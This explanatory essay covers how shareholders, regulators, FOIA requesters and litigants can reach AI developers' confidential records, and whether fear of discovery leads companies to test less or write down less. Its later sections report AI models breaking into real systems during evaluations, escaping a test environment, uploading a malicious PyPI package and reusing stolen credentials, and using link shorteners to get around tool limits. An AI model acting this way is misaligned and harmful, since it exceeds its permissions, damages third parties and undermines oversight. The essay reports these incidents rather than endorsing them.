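Protective orders apply only once somebody has sued. Shareholders and government agencies can demand an AI company's records without first suing it for damages, and different rules cover what they may do with those records. Secrets are generally safer with shareholders than in a lawsuit, because no competitor's lawyer reads them, and Delaware cut back shareholders' rights to records in 2025. Agencies can ask for far more, and how well they protect the information depends on the agency and what it promised the company.

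### Who can inspect the books

Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 have their legal home in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026). Section 220 of that state's corporation law lets any shareholder inspect a company's records for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to owning the shares. The shareholder must make this books-and-records demand in writing and under oath, and describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity. If the company refuses, or doesn't answer within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order the inspection.

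The law sets no minimum shareholding for demanding records, which matters more now that AI developers are going public. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), so anyone with a brokerage account can now buy them, including campaigners and competitors. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing and is aiming for 2027, according to Kanchwala (*OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). A competitor that demanded records to learn about training methods would still fail, because that purpose is unrelated to its interest as a shareholder.

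The two most common purposes are valuing the shares and investigating mismanagement. A shareholder who alleges mismanagement must show a "credible basis", meaning some evidence from which a court can infer possible wrongdoing. This is the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law.

The Delaware Supreme Court made the burden a little easier to meet in March 2026. A minority shareholder in Paramount had demanded records after news reports suggested that the controlling shareholder had blocked a sale. Paramount objected that some of the reporting relied on confidential sources and that some of the evidence dated from after the demand. A divided court ruled for the shareholder. It accepted sufficiently reliable hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, evidence from after the demand, according to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026). Skadden's *Hindsight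 is 2020* (2026) adds that the majority found nothing in Section 220 that forbids a court to consider later evidence.

A well-sourced newspaper story about a skipped safety review might therefore be enough to start an inspection of an AI company's records. Sworn testimony would be stronger evidence. Murati's statement in *Musk v. OpenAI* that Altman had misled her about a safety review would very likely give an OpenAI shareholder a credible basis. Evidence from one lawsuit can thus help someone else obtain the company's records.

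### The closed list

Until 2025, a shareholder who got this far could sometimes obtain executives' emails. In March of that year Delaware's governor signed amendments that replaced the court's broad discretion with a list. The text, as the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines "books and records" as nine things:

- the company's charter;
- its bylaws;
- minutes of shareholder meetings and written shareholder consents, for three years;
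- communications to shareholders generally, for three years;
- minutes of meetings of the board and its committees, and records of their actions;
- materials given to the board or a committee in connection with actions it took;
- annual financial statements, for three years;
- certain agreements that give shareholders a say over company decisions;
- questionnaires on whether directors and officers are independent.

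The amendments' list of records that shareholders can ordinarily inspect does not include emails or text messages. Zeberkiewicz, who helped draft the amendments, and Mammarella (2025) explain that a shareholder must meet a much higher standard to get them.

The court can order a company to produce records outside the list in two cases. If the company has no minutes or no annual accounts, the court can order their "functional equivalent". It can also order other specific records if the shareholder shows a "compelling need" and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those records are "necessary and essential".

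### How the court has read it so far

The first ruling on the new text came in an unusual case, *Moran v. Unation, Inc* (Wright, 2025). Robert Moran, the former chief executive and largest outside shareholder of Unation, a small events company, had paid $6 a share, and the company later sold stock at $3. He asked for 12 categories of records. Unation's chairman tried to answer the lawsuit himself, but a company can't do that without a lawyer. The court therefore took Moran's allegations as true and ordered Unation to hand over nearly everything he had asked for.

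The ruling's definitions will probably matter beyond this case. According to Reed Smith, Wright, a magistrate, held that a need is "compelling" if the records are pivotal to the shareholder's purpose and the information is not available from the listed records or any other source. A document is a functional equivalent of a listed record if a reasonable reader would learn substantially the same things from it. Under that test, tax returns could stand in for annual accounts.

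Shareholders have had less success against companies that appear in court. In February 2026 a GenScript shareholder sought bank statements, wire confirmations and invoices. In *Mu v. GenScript Corporation* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery judge had read everything the company produced and refused to order more.

The fullest test came that August, over the $12.3 billion sale of the payroll software company Dayforce to the investment firm Thoma Bravo. Dayforce had told its shareholders that no executive had discussed a future job with the buyer before signing. A day after the announcement, its chief executive, David Ossip, posted, "This will continue to be fun!!" Three shareholders demanded records, and Dayforce gave them 54 documents, but they also wanted the emails.

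Mitchell (2026), in *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*, agreed that there was a credible basis to investigate but refused to order Dayforce to produce the emails. Mitchell reasoned that the formal papers already "frame the issue" and that the shareholders had not shown that emails were the only meaningful source. Mitchell did order Dayforce to produce the financial forecasts that the board had reviewed at four meetings.

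One part of the ruling seems hard on shareholders. At some meetings the directors had met privately, and nobody had kept separate minutes of what they discussed. The shareholders argued that emails and notes should fill the gap. Mitchell replied that missing minutes do not prove that any such emails exist. It is difficult for an outsider to prove that a particular unseen document exists, let alone that it is essential. The ruling may also leave a company with thin minutes better off than one with none, since the second has to produce functional equivalents. (These are all rulings by magistrates, which a more senior judge of the same court can review, so the reading may change.)

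### Palantir and the investor accused of theft

The best precedent for a technology company that fears one of its shareholders predates the amendments. Marc Abramowitz first invested $100,000 in the data-analysis company Palantir in about 2003, through a firm called KT4, and he estimated that the stake grew to at least $60 million. In the summer of 2015, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, accused him of stealing the company's intellectual property.

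In August 2016 KT4 asked for financial information under its investment contract, but Palantir did not provide it. On September 1 Palantir amended the contract so that only investors with at least ten million shares had a right to information. KT4 had about 5.7 million. The amendment also let Palantir withhold anything it "reasonably considers to be a trade secret". Palantir sued in California over the alleged theft the same day. KT4 then demanded 22 categories of records under Section 220.

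Palantir had changed the contract, but KT4 could still demand records under the statute. Slights (2018), in *KT4 Partners LLC v. Palantir Technologies, Inc*, found a credible basis to investigate three things, including the amendments and Palantir's repeated failure to hold annual shareholder meetings. He ordered some records but not emails. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court gave KT4 emails about the amendments as well. Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Addresses Emails and Jurisdictional Use Conditions* explains that Palantir had ignored corporate formalities and lacked the usual minutes and resolutions, so there was little else to inspect.

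The investor kept his right to inspect even though he was accused of theft. But the emails were about who had changed a contract and why, not about Palantir's software. A company that keeps proper minutes would now have a much better chance of withholding its emails, though one that conducts its business by chat message could still have to hand them over as the functional equivalent of minutes.

### A demand about AI safety

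A shareholder in the imaginary company whose chatbot gave weapons advice before an attack might read about a failed test in the newspapers and want to know whether the directors ignored it. That is a proper purpose for demanding company records, because directors of Delaware companies can be personally liable for failing to oversee a serious risk, though such claims are hard to win.

The shareholder could get the minutes of the board and of any safety committee made up of directors. The twelve-page test report would be included only if somebody gave it to the directors in connection with something they did, such as approving the launch. If the directors heard a briefing and took no action, the company could argue that the slides fall outside the definition. That would be strange, because the shareholder wants to investigate the directors' failure to act on a warning. The minutes of that meeting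 would still be available, but they might record only that management gave an update on safety.

Access also depends on which body makes the decision. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, writes that the company's filing shows who can pause a release, and that investors should test whether that authority holds when the company misses a revenue target. If directors hold such a power, their minutes are on the list. If an executive or a staff panel holds it (OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board appears to be such a panel), the related papers are probably out of reach unless they went up to the board of directors.

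Both companies are public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good, and a shareholder might ask to see how the directors struck that balance. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that experts think Anthropic's governance arrangements leave it wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. That leeway makes it harder to find a credible sign that the company broke its pledge.

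Even where the test report is on the list, the company may black out any part not specifically related to the shareholder's purpose. This works well for dangerous material, because the shareholder needs to know that the model failed and that the directors knew, but doesn't need the prompts. The company can black out the prompts without proving that they are dangerous or that a competitor would pay for them, whereas in discovery it would have to argue burden or good cause. But it could also black out too much, and the shareholder would have to go back to court to find out.

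Model weights, source code and security plans are not on the list, and a shareholder would probably struggle to prove that they were essential to investigating the board. Directors have much broader rights. They can examine "other corporate records" for any purpose reasonably related to their role, and the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. An investor with a seat on the board of an AI company may therefore learn more than any outside shareholder.

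Section 220 also does not limit ordinary discovery. A shareholder who uses the minutes to write a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss can then request the emails and test reports like any other litigant. Most shareholders who find nothing suspicious in the board papers will stop there.

### What shareholders may do with the records

In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that corporate records inspected by shareholders are not presumed confidential, though the Court of Chancery can restrict their use (Duane Morris, *Delaware Supreme Court Addresses Confidentiality of Corporate Books and Records*, 2019). *Delaware Lawyer* (2020) adds that judges could not assume the need for secrecy was obvious and had to weigh its benefits and harms in each case.

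The amendments let a company itself impose "reasonable restrictions" on the confidentiality, use and distribution of the records it hands over. The company can also require that, if the shareholder sues, all of those records count as part of the complaint, so the shareholder cannot quote one damaging line without bringing in the rest. OpenAI might have wanted such a rule when Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's diary.

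Most companies will presumably send the papers under a signed confidentiality agreement, without going to court. Breaking such an agreement is a breach of contract, whereas breaking a court order can be contempt of court. The law doesn't require encryption or a separate computer, so board papers on AI safety may end up on the ordinary laptops of a small law firm or a pension fund. But the documents are few, which is probably a better protection than any clause in an agreement. Dayforce produced 54, compared with the more than 80,000 Anthropic produced in *Bartz*.

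### What a move to Texas would change

SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas, and Bloomberg Law reported in June that some investors did not want OpenAI and Anthropic to follow. Their main concern was shareholders' access to the courts.

The state where a company is incorporated determines which law governs shareholders' inspection of its records. A shareholder in Juul Labs, a vaping company with its main office in California, tried to use California's inspection statute. The Court of Chancery held that a shareholder in a Delaware corporation must rely on Section 220 alone, according to Duane Morris. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could keep its offices in San Francisco but reincorporate in Texas to put inspection of its records under that state's law.

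Texas also rewrote its inspection law in 2025, and the new law excludes most emails and text messages. Delaware's law now does much the same, so moving from Delaware to Texas would make a fairly small difference to how well a company keeps its secrets. The move would have more effect on the lawsuits that follow inspections, because Texas lets a company set a minimum shareholding for people who want to sue its directors on its behalf. Fewer such suits would mean less discovery and fewer ways for the public to learn what the directors knew.

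### What an agency can order

A regulator isn't limited to a fixed list of records. It can issue a civil investigative demand, which orders a company to produce documents or answer questions before the agency has filed a lawsuit or decided whether to. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, uses these demands routinely. In an ordinary lawsuit the complaint limits discovery, but at this stage there is no complaint, so the agency defines the subject. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand, and courts usually do so if the documents are reasonably relevant to the investigation.

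The FTC sent OpenAI a demand of this kind in 2023. It covered how the company trained and tested its models, how it handled false statements about real people, and a security lapse that had exposed some users' data. A single demand like this can cover most of what the parties in the four big AI lawsuits have fought over piece by piece.

*The Washington Post* obtained the FTC's demand to OpenAI and published it. The leak revealed the FTC's questions, which told competitors little beyond what worried the agency. There appears to be no public copy of OpenAI's answers, which would have been much more valuable. But the leak shows that somebody with access to the file was willing to give the demand to a reporter.

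Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to report on their business for a study, even if it suspects nobody of breaking the law. In 2025 it sent such orders to several companies that run companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta, and asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The answers should put safety evaluations from direct competitors in one agency's files. The FTC can publish its findings, but the law forbids it to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

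If the FTC sues, the records may become exhibits, and the court's protections replace those of the investigation. Confidential information has been poorly protected at that stage. Microsoft's Xbox plans became public during the FTC's case against the company, and Meta exposed Apple's and Snap's data in another FTC case.

### Freedom-of-information requests

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency has to release them unless an exemption applies. The FTC's own statute exempts documents that it obtains through a civil investigative demand. Protection for records that companies give to other agencies, or give voluntarily, mostly depends on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

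The Supreme Court made Exemption 4 much easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much money individual stores took in through food stamps. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, but the justices dropped that test. Information now qualifies if its owner customarily keeps it private and the government promised to do so too. The Court did not decide whether the promise is necessary.

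This closes some of the gap that trade-secret law leaves around dangerous information, because a company can easily show that it keeps a failed safeguard test private. It would still have to show that the test is "commercial", a term courts read broadly. But the rule treats a list of prompts that would help an attacker the same as a memo that would embarrass the chief executive. For people who think secrecy is the greater danger, it is now worse for evidence to be in a government file than in a court file, because a judge has to give reasons for sealing a court file.

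A promise of confidentiality also affects what a company can do if the government breaks it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the pesticide maker had given federal regulators research data over many years, under changing rules. The Supreme Court held that disclosing the data could count as taking Monsanto's property only if the law had promised secrecy when the company submitted it. An AI company should therefore get the promise in writing before it sends anything. The remedy is still only compensation, which might make up for the loss of a training method but would not help people harmed by a leaked weapons recipe.

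### What the AI laws promise

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and to send it summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law exempts these reports from California's public records act without requiring anyone to show competitive harm, so the exemption covers a report on a model that escaped its controls even if the report has no commercial value. The drawback is that the public can't obtain the report through a records request either.

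SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let developers leave trade secrets out of their published safety plans, so those secrets never appear in a document that anyone can request.

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act has the most detailed terms. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary. They must protect trade secrets and source code, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and delete the data once they no longer need it. The article also lists public and national security among the interests they must protect, while the labels in the New York authors' protective order mention neither. It is uncertain how well dozens of national authorities will follow these rules, and a breach would be hard to detect from outside.

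Federal arrangements in the United States are much less clear. The White House says that on August 1, 2026 it finalized a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. On September 1 the group sued four bodies, including the Commerce Department and the Office of the National Cyber Director, and asked for an early injunction.

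Protect Democracy is asking for the rules of the review, and the case for keeping those secret is much weaker than the case for keeping the results secret. Exemption 4 should not cover a policy that the government wrote itself, and a list of participants is hardly a trade secret. The group is a critic of the administration and doubts that the framework is really voluntary. Even if it is wrong about that, the secrecy should worry the companies too. If they are sending test results to Washington, outsiders cannot tell what the government has promised about keeping them confidential, who may read them, or when they will be deleted. The strength of an Exemption 4 claim may depend on what the government promised about confidentiality.

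### Evaluators' files

AI companies also give sensitive information to outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models can carry out long tasks on their own. An evaluator may hold a model's raw answers, notes on which safeguards failed, and sometimes confidential details the developer supplied to make the test realistic.

A private nonprofit evaluator is not subject to freedom-of-information law, but it can be subpoenaed under Rule 45, like the outside laboratory in the imaginary lawsuit. Its confidentiality agreement with the developer usually requires it to tell the developer about the subpoena, but does not excuse it from obeying. The developer can then ask a judge to protect the material. If the developer does not, perhaps because the case concerns a different company's model, the evaluator has to defend the files on its own, with a much smaller legal budget.

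Evaluators are also a tempting target because a single evaluator may have tested models from several competing developers. Someone suing one developer has no right to the others' results, and a judge should narrow a subpoena that asks for them. But a careless document search or a hack could expose every developer's results at once.

The simplest protection is for an evaluator to keep fewer records. It can publish its conclusions, return the raw transcripts to the developer and routinely delete its own copies, so long as it stops deleting once it has reason to expect a subpoena. The drawback is that a court, a regulator or a victim would want an independent copy of the test results if the developer later lost its own or described them wrongly. As a compromise, the evaluator could keep the scores and its correspondence about the launch, which show what the developer knew, and delete the working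 instructions for causing harm.

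## Whether the prospect of discovery discourages safety testing

An evaluator may delete its transcripts in case they are subpoenaed. Some lawyers and researchers expect AI developers to go further and run fewer tests, or avoid writing down bad results, because a failed test can be used as evidence in court. If they are right, campaigners for open courts also have reason to worry, because courts cannot unseal results that were never written down.

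### Why a company might prefer not to know

In the imaginary lawsuit over a chatbot's weapons advice, the victims could sue without the twelve-page test report, but they would have to prove that the company should have known about the danger. With the report, they can prove that it did know and launched anyway. The report could also expose the company to punitive damages, which usually require something worse than carelessness, such as ignoring a known danger. A lawyer who thought only about the next lawsuit might therefore wish that the company had never run the test.

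A company that wants to avoid creating evidence that could be used against it could skip the test. It could also run the test and report the results by phone, or write them up without recommendations so that nobody can later ask why it ignored them. If the results were only reported by phone, the testers would still remember what they found, but an engineer who joined a year later would have no record to read. Good red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, requires a lot of documentation. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke warn in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that companies have a reason not to create it if it could hurt them in court.

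The usual reply is that companies can also be held liable for not testing. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonably careful company would have done, and a careful company tests. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the Fifth Circuit held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. If courts treat chatbots the same way, a company that didn't test will have a poor defense, especially if all its competitors did. Testing also lets a company fix a fault before anyone gets hurt, which makes a lawsuit less likely.

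This reply is convincing for tests that the whole industry runs. It is weaker for a test that no one else has thought of, because victims would struggle to show that a reasonable company would have run it, and unusual tests are often the ones that find new dangers. The reply also barely applies to paperwork, because a jury will notice a missing test more easily than a missing memo. The fear of discovery therefore probably affects what companies write down more than what they test.

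Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is meant in part to keep the fear of lawsuits from discouraging repairs. Under the rule, plaintiffs can't use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the company had been negligent. So if the company retrained its chatbot after the attack, the victims could not use the retraining as evidence of negligence. But the rule doesn't cover the earlier test report.

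### Testing through lawyers

The obvious way to test without creating evidence that could be used in court is to have a lawyer run the test. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The related work product protection, which covers documents written with a lawsuit in mind, is a bad fit for testing before a launch. As Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) point out in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, a company can't reasonably expect a lawsuit over its precautions before they have failed.

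Eichen and colleagues recommend testing on two separate tracks. Engineers test the model's performance as usual, and a different team, hired by an outside law firm, looks for legal risks. They say the team's contract should state that the work is meant to support legal advice, its reports should tie each finding to a legal question, and only employees who need the results should see them. The recommendation draws on a lawsuit over a data breach at the retailer Target, which had run one investigation for business purposes and another for its lawyers. The court treated the lawyers' investigation as privileged. Eichen and colleagues think lawyer-led red-teaming would probably get the same treatment, but no court had ruled on it when they wrote.

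Whether privilege protects a test's results depends largely on whether the test answers a legal question. A lawyer who checks a hiring tool for bias against a protected group needs the results to advise on discrimination law. A test of whether a model helps people make weapons is mainly an engineering test, whoever commissions it. After a breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold security audits from the two previous years. The court found that the audits were a normal business function and that putting lawyers in charge of them did not make them privileged. The restaurant chain Arby's had more success withholding the work of a consultant who had only helped its lawyer judge whether it complied with the payment-card industry's security standard. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer might be a lawyer checking whether the company follows the safety plan it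 published under SB 53.

Privilege also covers only the communication, so opposing lawyers can still ask an employee under oath what the model does, even if the employee learned it from a privileged report. Sharing part of a report, or just a summary, with a regulator or the public can make the company lose its privilege over the rest. According to Eichen and colleagues, the safest course is to disclose nothing, or as little as possible. That makes sense as legal advice, but it is bad for safety because other developers could learn from the results.

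### OpenAI's Slack messages

Magistrate Judge Wang's order of October 1, 2025, in the New York copyright litigation is the closest a court has come to ruling on privileged AI testing. OpenAI had withheld Slack messages, emails and a spreadsheet. Wang read the disputed documents and ordered OpenAI to produce most of them.

The spreadsheet is the most relevant to safety testing because it recorded prompts and a model's answers, much as a red-team log does. OpenAI said that employees and lawyers had written the prompts after an in-house lawyer told them to work together on copyright compliance. Wang found no comments from a lawyer in the spreadsheet and no label marking it privileged or even confidential. Two entries suggested contacting the in-house lawyers, but that was not enough to establish privilege. Favro describes the ruling in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged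 Information*.

OpenAI had also withheld Slack discussions about the risks and safety of its models. In some of them, employees talked about not following legal advice, without saying what the advice was. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce most of these discussions too, but allowed it to black out passages that contained actual legal advice. She treated a Slack channel that OpenAI had set up at its general counsel's direction the same way, judging it message by message rather than letting OpenAI withhold all of it.

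Wang also held that the messages about LibGen, the pirate library, were not privileged. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025) reports that ten people took part in the conversation and that a lawyer's only contribution was to rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". The new name was presumably meant to be less revealing. Wang held that a channel's name is not privileged either.

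Favro thinks companies should label privileged documents and add a sentence explaining their legal purpose. That might have helped OpenAI a little, but its main problem was that the lawyers had hardly taken part. A company that wants privilege for its safety tests needs lawyers who actually use the results, and few lawyers would know how to use a table of a model's answers about viruses. An employee who asks a chatbot for legal advice about a bad result probably won't get privilege for that conversation either. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *U.S. v. Heppner* in February 2026 that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude is not an attorney.

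### The price of keeping a test secret

A second ruling in the same litigation shows that even a successful privilege claim can limit a company's defense. OpenAI had deleted two datasets of pirated books in 2022. In 2024 its lawyers told the authors that it had deleted them because it no longer used them, but it later said that all the reasons for the deletion were privileged. In November 2025 Wang decided that OpenAI had lost its privilege over the 2022 messages about the deletion, partly because denying that it had infringed copyright "willfully" amounted to claiming good faith.

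Judge Stein set that order aside in February 2026. In his *Opinion & Order* (2026), he explained that a company can deny wrongdoing and still keep its lawyers' advice secret. It loses the privilege only if it relies on the advice, for example by having employees testify that they thought their conduct was legal. OpenAI had promised not to do that. The promise could increase the damages it owes, because a court can cut copyright damages to $200 per infringement for a defendant who proves good faith, while a willful infringer can owe up to $150,000 per work.

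A developer sued over a chatbot's weapons advice would face a similar choice if lawyers had run its only safety tests. It could keep the results secret and lose its best evidence that it had been careful, or show them to the jury and probably have to hand over everything else about the tests. Most developers would surely want the jury to see a long record of testing, so lawyer-run tests seem more likely to supplement the ordinary ones than to replace them.

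### What lawyers do after a hack

The best evidence that fear of discovery changes behavior comes from cybersecurity. Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, about what companies do after a hack. Lawyers now run many investigations of hacks, mainly to keep the findings out of court. In 2020, outside lawyers directed 49% of the investigations by CrowdStrike, a large security firm.

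The lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their contact with the client's staff and preferred to hire firms that did not know the client's network. Increasingly, they asked for no final report. One investigator described working for a company whose lawyer specialized in real estate and knew nothing about payment-card security.

Some of this caution is a rational response to the case law. After a breach at Capital One, the security firm Mandiant wrote a report that went to the bank's board and dozens of its technical employees. The court counted this against the bank's claim that the report was written for its lawyers. A careful lawyer will conclude that fewer engineers should read the next report, even though they would be the ones to fix the problem.

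The study shows that these habits are common enough for people throughout the industry to describe them, but it can't show how many later breaches they caused. It also mostly concerns investigations after something has gone wrong, when a lawsuit is likely, whereas AI developers do much of their testing before launch. But FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* notes that lawyers also shape routine risk assessments to avoid leaving a paper trail. The companies still investigated incidents and assessed their risks, but they wrote less down.

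### A privilege for self-criticism

Courts could deal with this directly by protecting an organization's honest criticism of itself, whether or not a lawyer was involved. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice suit, a federal judge in Washington refused to make a hospital hand over the minutes of staff meetings about a patient's death. He thought doctors would not speak frankly if their words could be used in court. Companies have asked for this "self-critical analysis" privilege ever since, mostly without success.

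The Supreme Court was skeptical of a similar argument in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). The university wanted to withhold confidential reviews of professors in a discrimination case and argued that disclosure would make reviewers less candid. The justices replied that some reviewers might instead back up their opinions with specific examples. They were also reluctant to create a privilege when Congress had considered the subject and not provided one.

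Two years later, in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises*, the Ninth Circuit refused to let a company withhold the minutes of a ship's safety committee from an injured seaman. The judges thought that companies had plenty of other reasons to hold routine safety reviews, such as avoiding accidents, and seldom expected to keep them confidential. This is much the same as the reply that companies can be held liable for not testing, and it would apply to an AI company's routine tests before launch. The Ninth Circuit said in 2000 that it had never recognized the privilege, so developers in California can't count on it.

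Trial courts have sometimes disagreed about whether to protect voluntary safety reports from discovery. In 1997 a federal judge in Florida gave limited protection to reports that American Airlines pilots had filed voluntarily, in a case about a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a federal judge in Kentucky refused similar protection in a case about a crash at Lexington. An airline could not have known in advance which rule would apply, and unpredictable protection does little to encourage candid reporting.

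Judges reject the privilege partly because it would certainly harm the injured person, while the loss of candor it is meant to prevent is speculative. The cybersecurity interviews make that loss more plausible, but they come from a field where companies keep trying to use attorney-client privilege instead, so a new privilege wouldn't necessarily bring back the missing reports.

### Shields in medicine and aviation

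Congress has gone further than the courts in protecting safety analysis from discovery. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects "patient safety work product", which includes analysis that a hospital prepares for and sends to a certified patient safety organization. Lawyers generally can't obtain it for a malpractice suit. The act doesn't cover the patient's medical record or other original records, so the injured patient can still find out what happened. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use the act to withhold incident reports that state law already required.

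Aviation law draws a similar line. No part of a National Transportation Safety Board report on an accident, including its conclusions about the cause, may be used as evidence in a suit for damages over that accident, but the board's rules let lawyers use its investigators' factual reports. The board publishes a transcript of the relevant parts of a cockpit recording but not the audio. A judge may let the other side hear the audio only after listening privately and deciding that the transcript is not enough for a fair trial. Even then, the recording stays under a protective order.

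It is hard to tell whether these laws made people report more, and the evidence is weaker for the 2005 act. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that more than half of hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that nearly all of those thought it valuable. But the inspector general did not compare this with what hospitals would have reported without the act. An earlier study by the same office looked at Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2008, shortly before the act's detailed rules took effect. Staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. The most common reason for not reporting was that staff did not think they had to report the event, which protection from lawsuits does not change.

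We can learn even less about reporting from the NTSB's limits, because the board can compel evidence and does not depend on volunteers. A better example is the confidential reporting system that NASA has run for pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. NASA removes names, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days. Reports rose from a few hundred a month in the early years to several thousand. Air traffic grew and airlines started their own reporting programs in the same period, so the promise of protection can't explain all of the increase. The system also protects people mainly from the regulator, not from lawsuits.

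The most useful idea in these laws for AI is to separate facts from judgment. A shield could protect engineers' frank opinions about why a safeguard failed, while victims could still obtain the prompts, failure rates and launch decision under a protective order. Schwarcz and colleagues propose something similar for hacked companies, which would get confidentiality that doesn't depend on involving lawyers and in exchange would have to disclose specific forensic evidence. Without that duty to disclose, a company could move its worst facts into the protected document. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records requests but gives no shield against discovery.

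### What AI companies have published anyway

AI developers would be unlikely to publish detailed accounts of their models breaking into other organizations' computers if fear of lawsuits were silencing them, yet Anthropic has done so several times. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published July 30, describes three cases in which its models got into real systems during tests, and urges other developers to check for the same thing. Nine days earlier, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment.

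On September 9, Anthropic published a longer report that could help a plaintiff. It added a fourth incident and withdrew part of the July explanation, which had described the intrusions as closer to operational failures. The company now blamed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in the models. It said its pre-release tests had not warned it of misalignment this severe, but that it had described milder forms of both behaviors in earlier publications. A lawyer could cite those publications to argue that the company knew about the problem. Recklessness is also a legal term, and a finding of it can lead to punitive damages, although Anthropic used the word to describe its models' behavior, not its own.

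In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic released the full transcript. It also gave METR, the nonprofit evaluator, wide access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. That puts more records and potential witnesses outside the company, where a subpoena can reach them.

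Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed on October 9 and covers lesser problems, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or using link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools. Anthropic withheld the affected organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It did not mention lawsuits as a reason.

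These reports are good evidence that the prospect of discovery does not stop every company from writing down and publishing bad results, but weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. Anthropic had to tell the organizations its models had broken into, so it could not have kept the July and September incidents entirely secret. The October report is stronger evidence because outsiders might never have noticed some of the behavior in it, but the company says the impact was minimal, so there was less to sue over. No developer has yet published a report like the imaginary one after a user killed somebody.

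Anthropic also has its own reasons to be candid. It markets itself as a safety-minded company, and the September report uses the incidents to argue for slowing AI development. Publishing did have a downside, though not in court. The October disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

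### When companies compare notes

Three days after the September report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI progress for safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day. On September 18, four paying chatbot subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California, alleging an illegal agreement between competitors that made their subscriptions less valuable. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

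Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs say they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that their complaint also cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies called for government support for a global slowdown.

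If the suit reaches discovery, the plaintiffs will ask for the companies' communications with each other, which could include test results they exchanged to show why a slowdown was needed. Attorney-client privilege would not cover much of this. Companies can share privileged papers when they have a common legal interest, but two safety researchers comparing how their models escaped from a sandbox are not getting legal advice. The plaintiffs might also ask for drafts of Anthropic's September report, since it supports a "coordinated" approach to pacing AI development.

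The suit may be dismissed before discovery. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), an antitrust complaint has to include facts that suggest an actual agreement, a rule the Supreme Court adopted partly because antitrust discovery costs so much. Four executives praising the same idea in public may not be enough. The defense that a slowdown makes everyone safer might also fail, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Court rejected a safety argument for restricting competition. If safety is no defense, the companies can at least argue that their test results are irrelevant.

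Even an unsuccessful suit could make companies more careful about what they tell each other. That harm would differ from a drop in testing, because each developer would still know how its own model failed, but others might have to discover the same fault for themselves.

### What would count as proof

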